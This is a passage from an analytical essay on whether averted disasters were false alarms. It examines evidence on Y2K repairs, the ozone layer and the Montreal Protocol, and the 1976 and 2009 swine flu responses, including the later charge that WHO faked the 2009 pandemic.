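The clearest evidence that repairs averted failures comes from tests run before 2000, because it does not depend on how few failures occurred afterwards. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at a Michigan assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the time clocks needed to pay workers stopped working. In 1998 a Swedish utility did the same with a nuclear reactor's computers, and they shut the reactor down. The British Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired without repairs.

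Payment cards are the most straightforward example of an averted problem. Visa found that about 10% of card machines could not handle cards expiring in 2000. It asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards for a while, then threatened to fine banks that had not fixed their machines. In the last days of December 1999, machines that the British bank HSBC supplied to shops rejected valid cards because they checked dates four working days ahead and could not process the year 2000. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. Without the earlier repairs, shops in many countries would have had the same trouble at once.

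Large payroll, benefit, tax and banking systems belong in the same group. They relied heavily on dates and exchanged data with one another, and engineers found thousands of errors in them. The damage those errors would have caused is harder to estimate. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, said that without the last two years of work the world as people knew it would have ended. Judging by the systems that did fail, a more likely result is some weeks of late payments, wrong bills and manual clerical work, at considerable cost and with hardship for people living on benefits.

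Fears about electricity, telephones and water were mostly overestimates. These services kept running almost everywhere, including where preparation was poor. On 3 January 2000, Bruce McConnell, the director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, conceded that experts might have overestimated the vulnerability of such systems "by a little bit" (International Information Programs, 2000). Air traffic controllers, he noted as an example, switch to manual procedures whenever the radar goes down. The overestimate seems to have been larger than he suggested, given how far the forecasts for embedded chips had been from the test results. Still, the Swedish reactor shows that the risk was not zero, and several power stations shutting down together in a northern January would have been serious.

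The idea that one failure would set off others around the world was also too pessimistic. Thomas concludes that systems depended on one another less than people had feared, although he also credits the large companies at the centre of supply chains for repairing their own systems early. Quiggin seems to have been right that a thorough search for date errors cost more than it was worth for small businesses, schools and most office equipment.

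So the warning was right about one kind of system and badly wrong about others, which is why both sides can find so much evidence. Nobody knows how much of the money went to each. Australia's report on its programme, which cost an estimated A$12 billion, was 17 pages long and did not analyse costs and benefits. The American report was little better. The evidence therefore does not establish either Quiggin's claim that most of the spending was wasted or the Senate committee's verdict that all of it was necessary. The committee never compared the spending with a cheaper programme that concentrated on critical systems.

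It also matters when people could have known better. Quiggin says the evidence for fixing systems only when they failed was sufficient by early 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year. If the International Data Corporation's two American figures are comparable, about three-quarters of the country's spending came before 1999. In 1997 or 1998 a manager had alarming test results, little reliable information about embedded chips, and a deadline that could not move. Paying for a wide search was defensible then, but continuing to check fax machines in the autumn of 1999 was much less so.

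### How people remember it

Twenty-five years later, Quiggin thought hardly anyone had changed their mind. He wrote that programmers in large organisations remembered a huge effort that succeeded, while most other people remembered "another panic and false alarm". Quiggin cites no survey for this impression, but Thomas has a similar one and complains that people now use Y2K as an argument for ignoring expert warnings, including those about climate change.

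Quiggin is a sceptic about Y2K, but he does not accept that use of it. He contrasts decades of published climate research with Y2K, where almost nobody produced peer-reviewed work on how serious the problem was or what the alternatives would cost.

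## Ozone depletion and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer, about 15 to 35 kilometres above the ground, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would gradually destroy it. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later agreed to stop it almost entirely. Scientists had feared that a badly thinned ozone layer would cause a surge in skin cancer. That surge did not come, and some people now remember the episode as a false alarm.

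Critics of Y2K spending could point to countries that had done little. The Montreal Protocol has no such comparison group, because winds mix CFCs throughout the atmosphere, and a country that did nothing got the same protection as everyone else. Estimates of what would have happened without the treaty therefore come from computer models. But scientists can directly study the kind of damage they say the treaty prevented elsewhere, because a hole in the ozone layer has opened over Antarctica nearly every spring since about 1980.

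### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs consist of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn and they react with almost nothing, which made them attractive to manufacturers. Because they are so unreactive, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out. The two most common kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, last about 50 and 100 years on average. Air currents slowly carry them into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off their chlorine atoms.

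A free chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), which leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up and the chlorine is free again:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine is a catalyst. It comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound such as hydrogen chloride.

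Over most of the world, the chlorine is mainly in such stable compounds and does little harm. Antarctica is different because a ring of wind called the polar vortex forms around the continent in winter. The vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, or NOAA (2026). Reactions on the cloud particles turn the stable compounds into chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into atoms, which destroy nearly all the ozone at some altitudes within weeks. The size of the hole therefore depends on the weather as well as on the amount of chlorine.

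### From the first warning to the treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, then at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning about CFCs in *Nature* in June 1974. Without any measurements of ozone loss, they worked out that CFCs must end up in the stratosphere, where their chlorine would destroy ozone, and concluded that the damage would continue for decades after production stopped.

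Consumers began to avoid spray cans, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. World production of the two main CFCs fell after 1974 but started rising again in the 1980s as other uses grew.

Manufacturers objected that the theory rested on unproven models. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It largely gave up its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation no longer seemed likely.

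The US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant. Its estimate rose from about 7% in 1976 to about 16% in 1979, then fell to only 2–4% in 1984, mostly because chemists had revised the speeds of important reactions. Someone following the subject in 1984 could reasonably have thought that the danger Molina and Rowland warned about had been overestimated.

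In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors and scientists were still checking them. No model had predicted such a large loss, because none included reactions on cloud particles. The warnings had therefore greatly understated the damage over Antarctica, where it was worst.

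### What governments did not know when they signed

Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries got ten more years to comply.

When countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Some scientists blamed changes in the winds, and others blamed the solar cycle. NASA was flying research aircraft into the hole that month to find the cause. Its first results, released two weeks after the signing, showed that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. There was also no agreed evidence of ozone loss outside Antarctica until an international panel reported some in March 1988. Within days of that report,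 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Governments therefore acted on a well-supported mechanism, an unexplained ozone hole and forecasts that had changed by a factor of at least four. The decision was still sensible. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. On those figures, even a 1% chance of the full benefit, with no benefit otherwise, was worth about $36 billion, more than the treaty's cost.

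But the 1987 terms would not have been enough. Halving production of a gas that lasts for a century only slows its build-up. After scientists had established the cause of the hole, governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes.

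Harry Slaper and colleagues compared these stages in *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements* (1996). They calculated that skin cancer rates would have quadrupled by 2100 with no restrictions and doubled under the original Montreal terms. Under the Copenhagen terms, the increase would peak at almost 10% around 2060. So most of the protection came from amendments that governments adopted after the science had become much firmer. The 1987 treaty gave them a working agreement they could tighten quickly.

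### Simulating the world without a treaty

To estimate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol, researchers assume a rate at which CFC production would have grown. They then use a model of the atmosphere to calculate how much chlorine would have reached the stratosphere, how much ozone it would have destroyed, and how much more ultraviolet light would have reached the ground. To estimate the effect on skin cancer, they also use medical data on how cancer rates rise with exposure to ultraviolet light.

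*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), by Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues, is the best-known simulation of this kind. It assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. In the 2050s ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed to almost zero, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that now cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060 the summer level of sunburn-causing radiation in the northern mid-latitudes had more than doubled.

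In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated what the treaty had accomplished by 2013. Their model used the winds and temperatures recorded each year, so only the chemistry differed from reality. They found that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and ozone loss over the northern mid-latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%. A deep hole would also have opened over the Arctic in the unusually cold spring of 2011.

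In a 2020 report, the EPA estimated that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100. These totals are much larger than anything that could have happened by 2013 because they cover so many generations, and most of the cases lie in the future. The estimate also assumes that people would have gone on spending as much time in the sun as before. If sunburn had come twice as fast, many people would surely have stayed indoors more or covered up, which would also have been a loss, but not one that cancer figures would include.

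The assumption of endless growth is harder to accept. Long before 2065, people would have noticed that the ozone layer was disappearing, and governments would presumably have acted. Newman and colleagues model a world in which governments never act, so their later figures overstate what the 1987 treaty achieved compared with a treaty signed in, say, 2000. Delay would still have done lasting damage, because CFCs remain in the air for so long. The results for 2013 are a better measure of the treaty's effect, since they require only that the production growth of the mid-1980s would have continued for another 25 years.

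### Whether a simulated disaster proves anything

A sceptic can object that nobody observed any of this. A programmer can make a model produce any catastrophe, and no observation can disprove a forecast about a world that never existed. This is right as a general caution, and a simulation is credible only as far as its parts have passed real-world tests.

Scientists have confirmed many of the steps by which CFCs destroy ozone. Chemists measured the reaction rates in laboratories, and researchers using instruments on aircraft detected chlorine destroying ozone over Antarctica in 1987. Most of the chlorine from volcanoes and sea salt dissolves in rain before it reaches the stratosphere, although some sceptics argued that these sources supplied most of the chlorine there. Satellites also detected hydrogen fluoride in the stratosphere, where it has almost no natural source and is an expected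 product of the breakdown of CFCs.

The same theory also predicted that in the real world, where production stopped, chlorine would peak and then fall slowly, and ozone loss would shrink with it. In a 2018 paper, Susan Strahan and Anne Douglass of NASA tested this with satellite measurements of the Antarctic stratosphere from 2005 to 2016. Chlorine fell by about 0.8% a year, and winter ozone loss shrank by about 20% over the period.

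A breach of the Protocol provided an even better test. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, and its concentration in the air had been falling steadily. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes a year, and suspected new production in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. After the Chinese authorities cracked down, global emissions fell back to about their earlier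 level by 2019.

This episode was a small version of the missing comparison group. The atmosphere's recovery slowed within a few years of some factories breaking the rules, and it sped up again when they stopped. The episode also suggests that CFCs had not become obsolete, because manufacturers still found them cheap enough to use illegally. It was too short and small to visibly affect the ozone layer itself, so it supports the first steps of the simulations more than the last ones.

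Nobody has tested the most dramatic model results, such as the collapse of ozone over the tropics in the 2050s, because they assume far more chlorine than the atmosphere has ever contained. The evidence that the treaty averted serious ozone loss is very strong, but the accuracy of a figure such as 67% depends on how well the model simulates those conditions.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

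Individual years are a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the weakest in decades. The World Meteorological Organization, or WMO (2026), reports that ozone loss peaked at 36.7 million tons, over a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging about 25 million square kilometres, although NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) notes that it was not as deep as other large holes.

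Chlorine levels hardly changed between the springs of 2025 and 2026. NOAA scientists attribute the hole's growth to an unusually large polar vortex, which the weather below had not disturbed. Newman estimates that with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000, the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, which is roughly another 10 to 20 percent of its average area. People can cite 2025 as evidence that the problem is solved or 2026 as evidence that the treaty failed.

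Wang, Solomon and colleagues addressed this problem in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025). They used models to work out which months and altitudes should gain the most ozone as CFCs decline, and how that pattern differs from the changes that weather produces by chance. They then looked for the pattern in satellite records beginning in 2005. By 2018 it was clear enough to attribute the recovery, with 95% confidence, to the fall in ozone-depleting substances.

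Recovery is far from complete. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

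Those dates may slip because the treaty still lets manufacturers use ozone-depleting substances as raw material for other chemicals, an exemption based on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% typically escapes. They also find that production for this use is growing, although negotiators expected it to decline. Unless governments act, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the mid-latitudes by about seven years.

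Spotting such leaks requires measurements that do not depend on what countries report. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. They did agree on $695 million in 2027–2029 funding for the fund that helps developing countries comply.

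### How the success came to look like a scare

The first people to call ozone depletion a false alarm did so before the ozone layer began to recover. Ronald Bailey, an American science journalist, covered ozone depletion in his 1993 book *Ecoscam: The False Prophets of Ecological Apocalypse*, along with global warming and overpopulation. He generally thought that such fears might contain some truth but that their promoters vastly exaggerated them.

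*Bad News Bearers*, David Lips's approving review of the book in *Reason*, added an example from the year before. On 3 February 1992, NASA scientists told reporters that an ozone hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere. *Time* put the story on its cover, and President George H. W. Bush brought forward the American phase-out of CFCs. On 30 April, NASA announced that no hole had appeared. Lips reasonably complains that the second briefing got little attention.

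The February warning did have some basis. Research aircraft had found record levels of chlorine monoxide in the north, and a hole could have formed if the Arctic had stayed cold. But it had warmed in late January, which removed the clouds that the ozone-destroying reactions need, so the danger that year was milder than feared. In 2011 the cold lasted into spring, and the Arctic lost ozone on a scale that scientists compared to the Antarctic hole, even though chlorine had been falling for a decade. It is fair to criticise NASA for publicising preliminary results so dramatically, but that is weak evidence about whether CFCs were dangerous.

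Lips also cites the April briefing, where Robert Watson of NASA conceded that the extra radiation from the predicted ozone loss would be about what a person gets by moving 100 miles south, roughly from Washington to Richmond, Virginia. Lips took this as proof that ozone depletion was relatively benign. For one person it was, but a small increase in risk for hundreds of millions of people still means many more cancers, as in Geoffrey Rose's version of the prevention paradox. Watson's comparison also applied to the losses scientists expected with the phase-out already under way, and without any controls the extra radiation would eventually have been much greater.

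Critics were right to doubt some other claims. In the early 1990s newspapers reported that ultraviolet light was blinding sheep in southern Chile, and Al Gore repeated similar stories about rabbits and salmon in *Earth in the Balance*. Researchers who examined the sheep found an ordinary eye infection.

Thirty years later, in 2022, the American commentator Matt Walsh suggested that the ozone hole had never been worth worrying about, since people had panicked over it for years and then stopped mentioning it. Bailey had at least disputed the evidence, but Walsh took the public's silence as evidence that there had been no danger. This is a nearly pure example of the prevention paradox. The public did lose interest, but the hole is still there, and scientists measure it every year.

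The critic whom Alex Tabarrok answered in his "prophet's paradox" extract on Marginal Revolution complained that people in the 1980s had warned of skin cancer from ozone loss and that the disaster did not happen. But the most alarming projections described what would happen if the world kept releasing more CFCs, and the world stopped. Official statistics do not show the cancers this prevented, because skin cancer rates rose in many countries anyway as people sunbathed more and doctors got better at finding tumours.

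## The swine flu responses of 1976 and 2009

Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol in stages as the science improved. By contrast, within about two months of a small swine flu outbreak at one army base in 1976, the American government had promised to vaccinate the whole population, without deciding what evidence would make it stop. The pandemic never came. In 2009 a different swine flu virus did cause a mild pandemic, and critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of having faked it.

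Both episodes turned out milder than the warnings had suggested, but the precautions explain none of the difference in 1976 and little of it in 2009.

### The outbreak at Fort Dix

A flu pandemic can start when a virus appears that few people are immune to. In January 1976 thousands of recruits arrived at Fort Dix, a training base in New Jersey, and many soon fell ill. Most had that winter's ordinary flu, but laboratories found that five soldiers, including one who had died, were infected with a virus normally seen in pigs. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study written for the next administration's health secretary, reports that the soldier who died had refused to go to hospital and had gone on an overnight hike.

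Army doctors eventually identified 13 soldiers whom the virus had killed or put in hospital. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) puts the number of infected recruits at about 230, based on blood tests. None of the patients investigators interviewed had been near a pig in the previous six months, so the virus was passing from person to person.

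Flu specialists had good reasons to worry. They believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. The last two times a radically new strain had appeared, in 1957 and 1968, a pandemic had followed. Many specialists also thought pandemics came about every 11 years, which made the next one nearly due. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne said so in the *New York Times* the same week laboratories identified the Fort Dix virus.

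Pandemics had not actually followed an 11-year cycle. Walter Dowdle, who ran the laboratory at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) that identified the virus, explains in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that specialists had wrongly counted a 1947 epidemic as the arrival of a new type of virus. Without the 1947 epidemic, the gaps between pandemics since 1890 were 28, 39 and 11 years.

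Some early evidence also pointed against a pandemic. The last known swine flu patient at Fort Dix entered hospital on 9 February. Health workers looked hard for the virus in the surrounding area and by 19 March had confirmed flu in 301 people, all with the ordinary strain.

### One decision where there should have been two

On 10 March the CDC's vaccine advisers met to decide what to recommend. Neustadt and Fineberg later asked them how likely they had thought a pandemic was. Kilbourne had thought it very likely, but most of the others gave figures between 2% and 20%. None of them had mentioned a number at the meeting, because they regarded such guesses as unscientific.

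They did face a real deadline. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next winter's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months. But this deadline applied only to making the vaccine, which nobody could inject before the summer.

One adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. He asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter who was in the room recalled that nobody answered.

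David Sencer, the director of the CDC, had discussed storing the vaccine with his staff the day before the meeting and rejected the idea. A vaccine takes about two weeks to produce immunity, whereas flu makes people ill within days of infection, and air travellers could carry it across the country before clinics were ready. Three days after the meeting, Sencer finished a memo in which he called the situation "go or no go". He recommended buying vaccine for everyone and trying to immunise 213 million people in three months, at a cost of $134 million.

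The stated risk grew as the warning moved up the government. The advisers' private estimates of 2–20% became a "strong possibility" in Sencer's memorandum. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Neustadt and Fineberg point out that the advisers' odds may have applied separately to spread and to severity. An adviser who gave 2% to each would have put the chance of another 1918 at one in 2,500. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, with the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin beside him.

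In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it. It could have ordered the vaccine in March and announced a trigger for mass vaccination that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Their criticism does not rely on hindsight, because almost everyone except Kilbourne had told Sencer that a pandemic probably would not come, and he should have planned for that possibility.

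Rough arithmetic supports them. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that the 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country about $7 billion. Suppose that swine flu had a 10% chance of doing the same and that vaccination could prevent half the harm. The programme would then prevent an average of $350 million in losses, at a cost of about $134 million. It would break even at a chance of about 4%, and some of the advisers' private guesses were higher than that and some were lower.

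Suppose that waiting for a second outbreak before vaccinating would have lost a quarter of the lives the vaccine could save, or about 9,000 in a pandemic like that of 1957. The vaccine's worst side effect, which nobody had measured at the time, killed about one recipient in 2 million, or roughly 100 people if every American had taken it. On these figures, early vaccination was the better choice as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 1%, so Sencer's preference for it in March was not foolish. His mistake was to commit the government then to vaccinations that could not begin until months later, when it would know much more.

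By the time WHO convened experts in Geneva on 7 April 1976, nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else in the world, and Dowdle writes that the outbreak was beginning to look like an isolated event. A British editorial in *Nature* urged caution about mass vaccination. In a structured exercise in April and May, 15 American specialists put the chance of further outbreaks at 10% and thought an epidemic would more likely resemble the pandemics of 1957 or 1968 than that of 1918. By October the virus had also failed to appear during the southern hemisphere's winter, which should have lowered the estimate further.

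None of this led the government to reconsider. Ford had not said what would make him change course, and his advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials ask Alexander's question before they start, so that they know what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead.

In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne still argued that the science of the time had supported immediate vaccination. The two sides disagree partly about how quickly people could be vaccinated. Leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. In 1957, however, the flu arrived earlier than expected, before most of the available vaccine had reached anyone.

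### Vaccination without a disease

The programme started late. Trials showed that one dose did not protect children, and the manufacturers refused to release any vaccine until the government accepted liability for side effects. Congress was slow to agree. In August, a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Tests ruled out flu within days, but the scare led Congress to pass the liability bill in about a week. The public concluded from the manufacturers' demand that something must be wrong with the vaccine.

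Vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October three elderly people with heart disease died in Pittsburgh shortly after getting their shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Donald Millar, who ran the national programme, explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some would inevitably die soon after a flu shot. Neustadt and Fineberg think he should have told the public this before the programme started.

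In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralysis that usually passes but can kill. A state official found earlier reports of the syndrome after flu shots, and more cases soon followed. On 16 December the government suspended the programme, and mass vaccination never resumed.

The suspicion proved correct. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) reports 1,098 cases nationwide between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently had the vaccine. Compared with unvaccinated people, those who had the vaccine faced an extra risk of just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. About 45 million people had received the vaccine, so it probably caused around 400 cases.

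Meanwhile, only one new case of swine flu, in Missouri, had no direct link to pigs. Vaccination cannot explain this, because the virus had already stopped spreading in February, eight months before anyone got a shot. Only about a fifth of Americans were vaccinated, and the virus did not spread in other countries either, although they had no comparable programme. Hansen and Tickner class the episode as one of only four genuine false alarms among 88 alleged ones.

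Sencer lost his job in February 1977. Almost thirty years later, when governments were worrying about bird flu, he and Millar defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that when lives are at stake it is better to do too much than too little. They also make the fair point that the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome was intolerable because swine flu was not spreading. If it had been, the dangers of the disease would have far outweighed that risk.

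They are less defiant in their list of lessons, where they accept that the decision to start vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserves "serious question and debate", and that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to stop. They are less convincing when they call the risk of unnecessary costs minimal, because they cite only the direct cost of $137 million and leave out several hundred cases of paralysis and the harm to the CDC's reputation. They also say that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but the second fact listed in Sencer's memorandum was that the new virus was related to the one implicated in that pandemic.

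### The first reports from Mexico in 2009

In April 2009, American laboratories identified a new flu virus of pig origin in two children in California, while Mexico was reporting severe pneumonia in young adults. On 24 April, WHO said that Mexico City had seen more than 850 cases of pneumonia, 59 of them fatal. Taken at face value, these figures gave a death rate of about 7%.

However, hospitals see only the sickest patients, and many of these people turned out not to have the new flu. In May, Christophe Fraser and colleagues published a better, though still very uncertain, estimate in *Science*. About 23,000 people in Mexico had probably caught the virus by late April, they estimated, and about 0.4% of them had died, which made it comparable to the 1957 pandemic. If a quarter of the world's population had caught the virus and 0.4% of them had died, the pandemic would have killed nearly 7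 million people.

WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June, when countries had confirmed almost 30,000 cases. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, said she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days. The declaration depended only on how far the virus had spread. Under guidance WHO had published in April, declaring a pandemic required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another.

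The declaration had financial consequences because several European governments had signed advance contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. This is why the wording of WHO's definition of a pandemic became so contentious.

### Did WHO change its definition?

A page on WHO's website described a flu pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" until WHO removed the phrase shortly after the 2009 outbreak began. Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, complained that WHO had dropped the requirement for severe disease just before a virus appeared that met the new definition but not the old one. Inside Story reports that they blamed WHO's rigid attachment to its existing plans and did not allege a conspiracy with drug companies.

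WHO replied that its definition had never changed. Keiji Fukuda, its chief adviser on pandemic flu, told reporters in January 2010 that every textbook defined a pandemic as the worldwide spread of a disease. A WHO spokesman said a pandemic "has nothing to do with severity or number of deaths".

Two American specialists in risk communication, Sandman and Lanard, reviewed WHO's older documents that month and found these statements misleading. In its 1999 guidance, WHO said it would declare a pandemic when serious illness and death were likely "in at least one segment of the population". In its 2005 plan, it listed severity among the factors it might consider when raising the alert level. Only the 2009 guidance left severity out of its description of pandemic stages.

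The critics were right that the wording had changed, but the same documents undermine the charge that WHO changed it so that it could declare a pandemic. WHO had been revising the guidance since 2007, well before the virus appeared. Sandman and Lanard also argue that the older rules would have forced WHO to declare a pandemic sooner. The 1999 version required outbreaks in one country, spread to others, and serious illness in some part of the population, and the new virus met all of those conditions in the spring. The new rules required wider spread, which delayed the declaration.

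### Worst cases and unused vaccine

Governments had to plan before they knew how deadly the virus was. In July 2009 the British government published a worst case of 65,000 deaths. It cut the figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. The country counted 457 deaths. In August a panel of scientific advisers to President Barack Obama described a plausible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The later official estimate was about 12,470 deaths, as Medical Xpress (2013) reports.

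The British figure of 65,000 deaths was a worst case rather than a forecast, meant to help hospitals plan for what they might face. A good worst case should usually turn out too high. But newspapers put the figure in headlines, and few reports gave the rest of the range, so readers could hardly be expected to treat it as the upper end.

Vaccine orders reflected the same caution. France ordered 94 million doses, enough to give about three-quarters of its population two doses each, and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. Trials in September had shown that one dose was enough for most adults, which made about half of such an order unnecessary. By then the public was also losing interest. In the United States, about 40 million doses, worth about $260 million, expired in June 2010 and had to be thrown away. Germany later burned about 16 million.

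Some governments could have limited these losses. Britain's contract with Baxter let the government cancel if it no longer needed the vaccine, but its contract with GlaxoSmithKline did not, so officials had to negotiate a smaller order. In the GlaxoSmithKline contract, Britain had committed itself early without arranging a way to stop, as the American government had in 1976.

### Why estimates of the dead differ so much

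By August 2010, when WHO declared the pandemic over, countries had reported about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths. Critics compared this with the estimated hundreds of thousands of people who die of seasonal flu each year, and concluded that the pandemic had been trivial.

That comparison is invalid because the two numbers measure different things. A death was counted as confirmed only if a laboratory found the new virus in a sample and the government reported the result. Most people who die of flu are never tested. Many die of a bacterial pneumonia or a heart attack brought on by the flu, sometimes after the virus has become undetectable. Large parts of Africa and Asia had hardly any laboratories that could do the test. Estimates for seasonal flu, by contrast, come from statistical models designed to include all these deaths.

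Two research groups later modelled the pandemic's death toll. Fatimah Dawood of the CDC and colleagues (2012) used surveys in 12 countries to estimate how many people of each age had fallen ill. They multiplied those numbers by death rates among sick people in five rich countries, then raised the result for poorer regions, where people are more likely to die of any lung infection. They estimated about 284,500 deaths in the virus's first year, with a range of 151,700 to 575,400. About 80% of those who died were under 65.

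Lone Simonsen and colleagues (2013) used death records instead. They measured how far deaths from respiratory disease rose above normal levels in about 20 countries as the virus spread, then extrapolated to the rest of the world. They estimated 123,000 to 203,000 deaths in the last nine months of 2009. This is lower than the estimate by Dawood and colleagues partly because it covers a shorter period and leaves out deaths from heart disease, which made up more than a quarter of the Dawood total.

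| Source of the figure | Deaths worldwide |
|---|---|
| Laboratory-confirmed deaths reported to WHO | about 18,500 |
| Simonsen and colleagues, respiratory deaths, April to December 2009 | 123,000–203,000 |
| Dawood and colleagues, respiratory and heart deaths, first year | 151,700–575,400 |
| WHO's "best case" for a future pandemic, published in 2005 | 2–7.4 million |

Both models depend on weak data from poor countries, where Dawood and colleagues think more than half of the deaths occurred. Still, the two groups used different methods and agree that the true death toll was many times the confirmed count, and that the pandemic was far milder than WHO had prepared for. Even the highest estimate is less than a third of the lowest figure in WHO's best case.

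Total deaths also understate the harm, because the victims were unusually young, while seasonal flu mainly kills old people. CIDRAP's *Analysts say WHO communication errors spurred 'false pandemic' charges* cites an American study that counted the years of life lost. By that measure, the 2009 pandemic was at least as bad as a severe flu season and possibly worse than the 1968 pandemic.

### The charge of a fake pandemic

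Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, led the criticism of WHO. He chaired the health subcommittee of the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. In December 2009 he proposed an inquiry into "faked pandemics", alleging that drug companies had influenced scientists and officials to alarm governments so that they would waste money on vaccines nobody needed.

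In his June 2010 report for the assembly, the British MP Paul Flynn accused WHO and national governments of wasting large sums and frightening people without good reason. He objected especially to WHO's secrecy about the emergency committee that advised Chan on declaring the pandemic. WHO had refused to name the members, so outsiders could not check whether they had ties to manufacturers.

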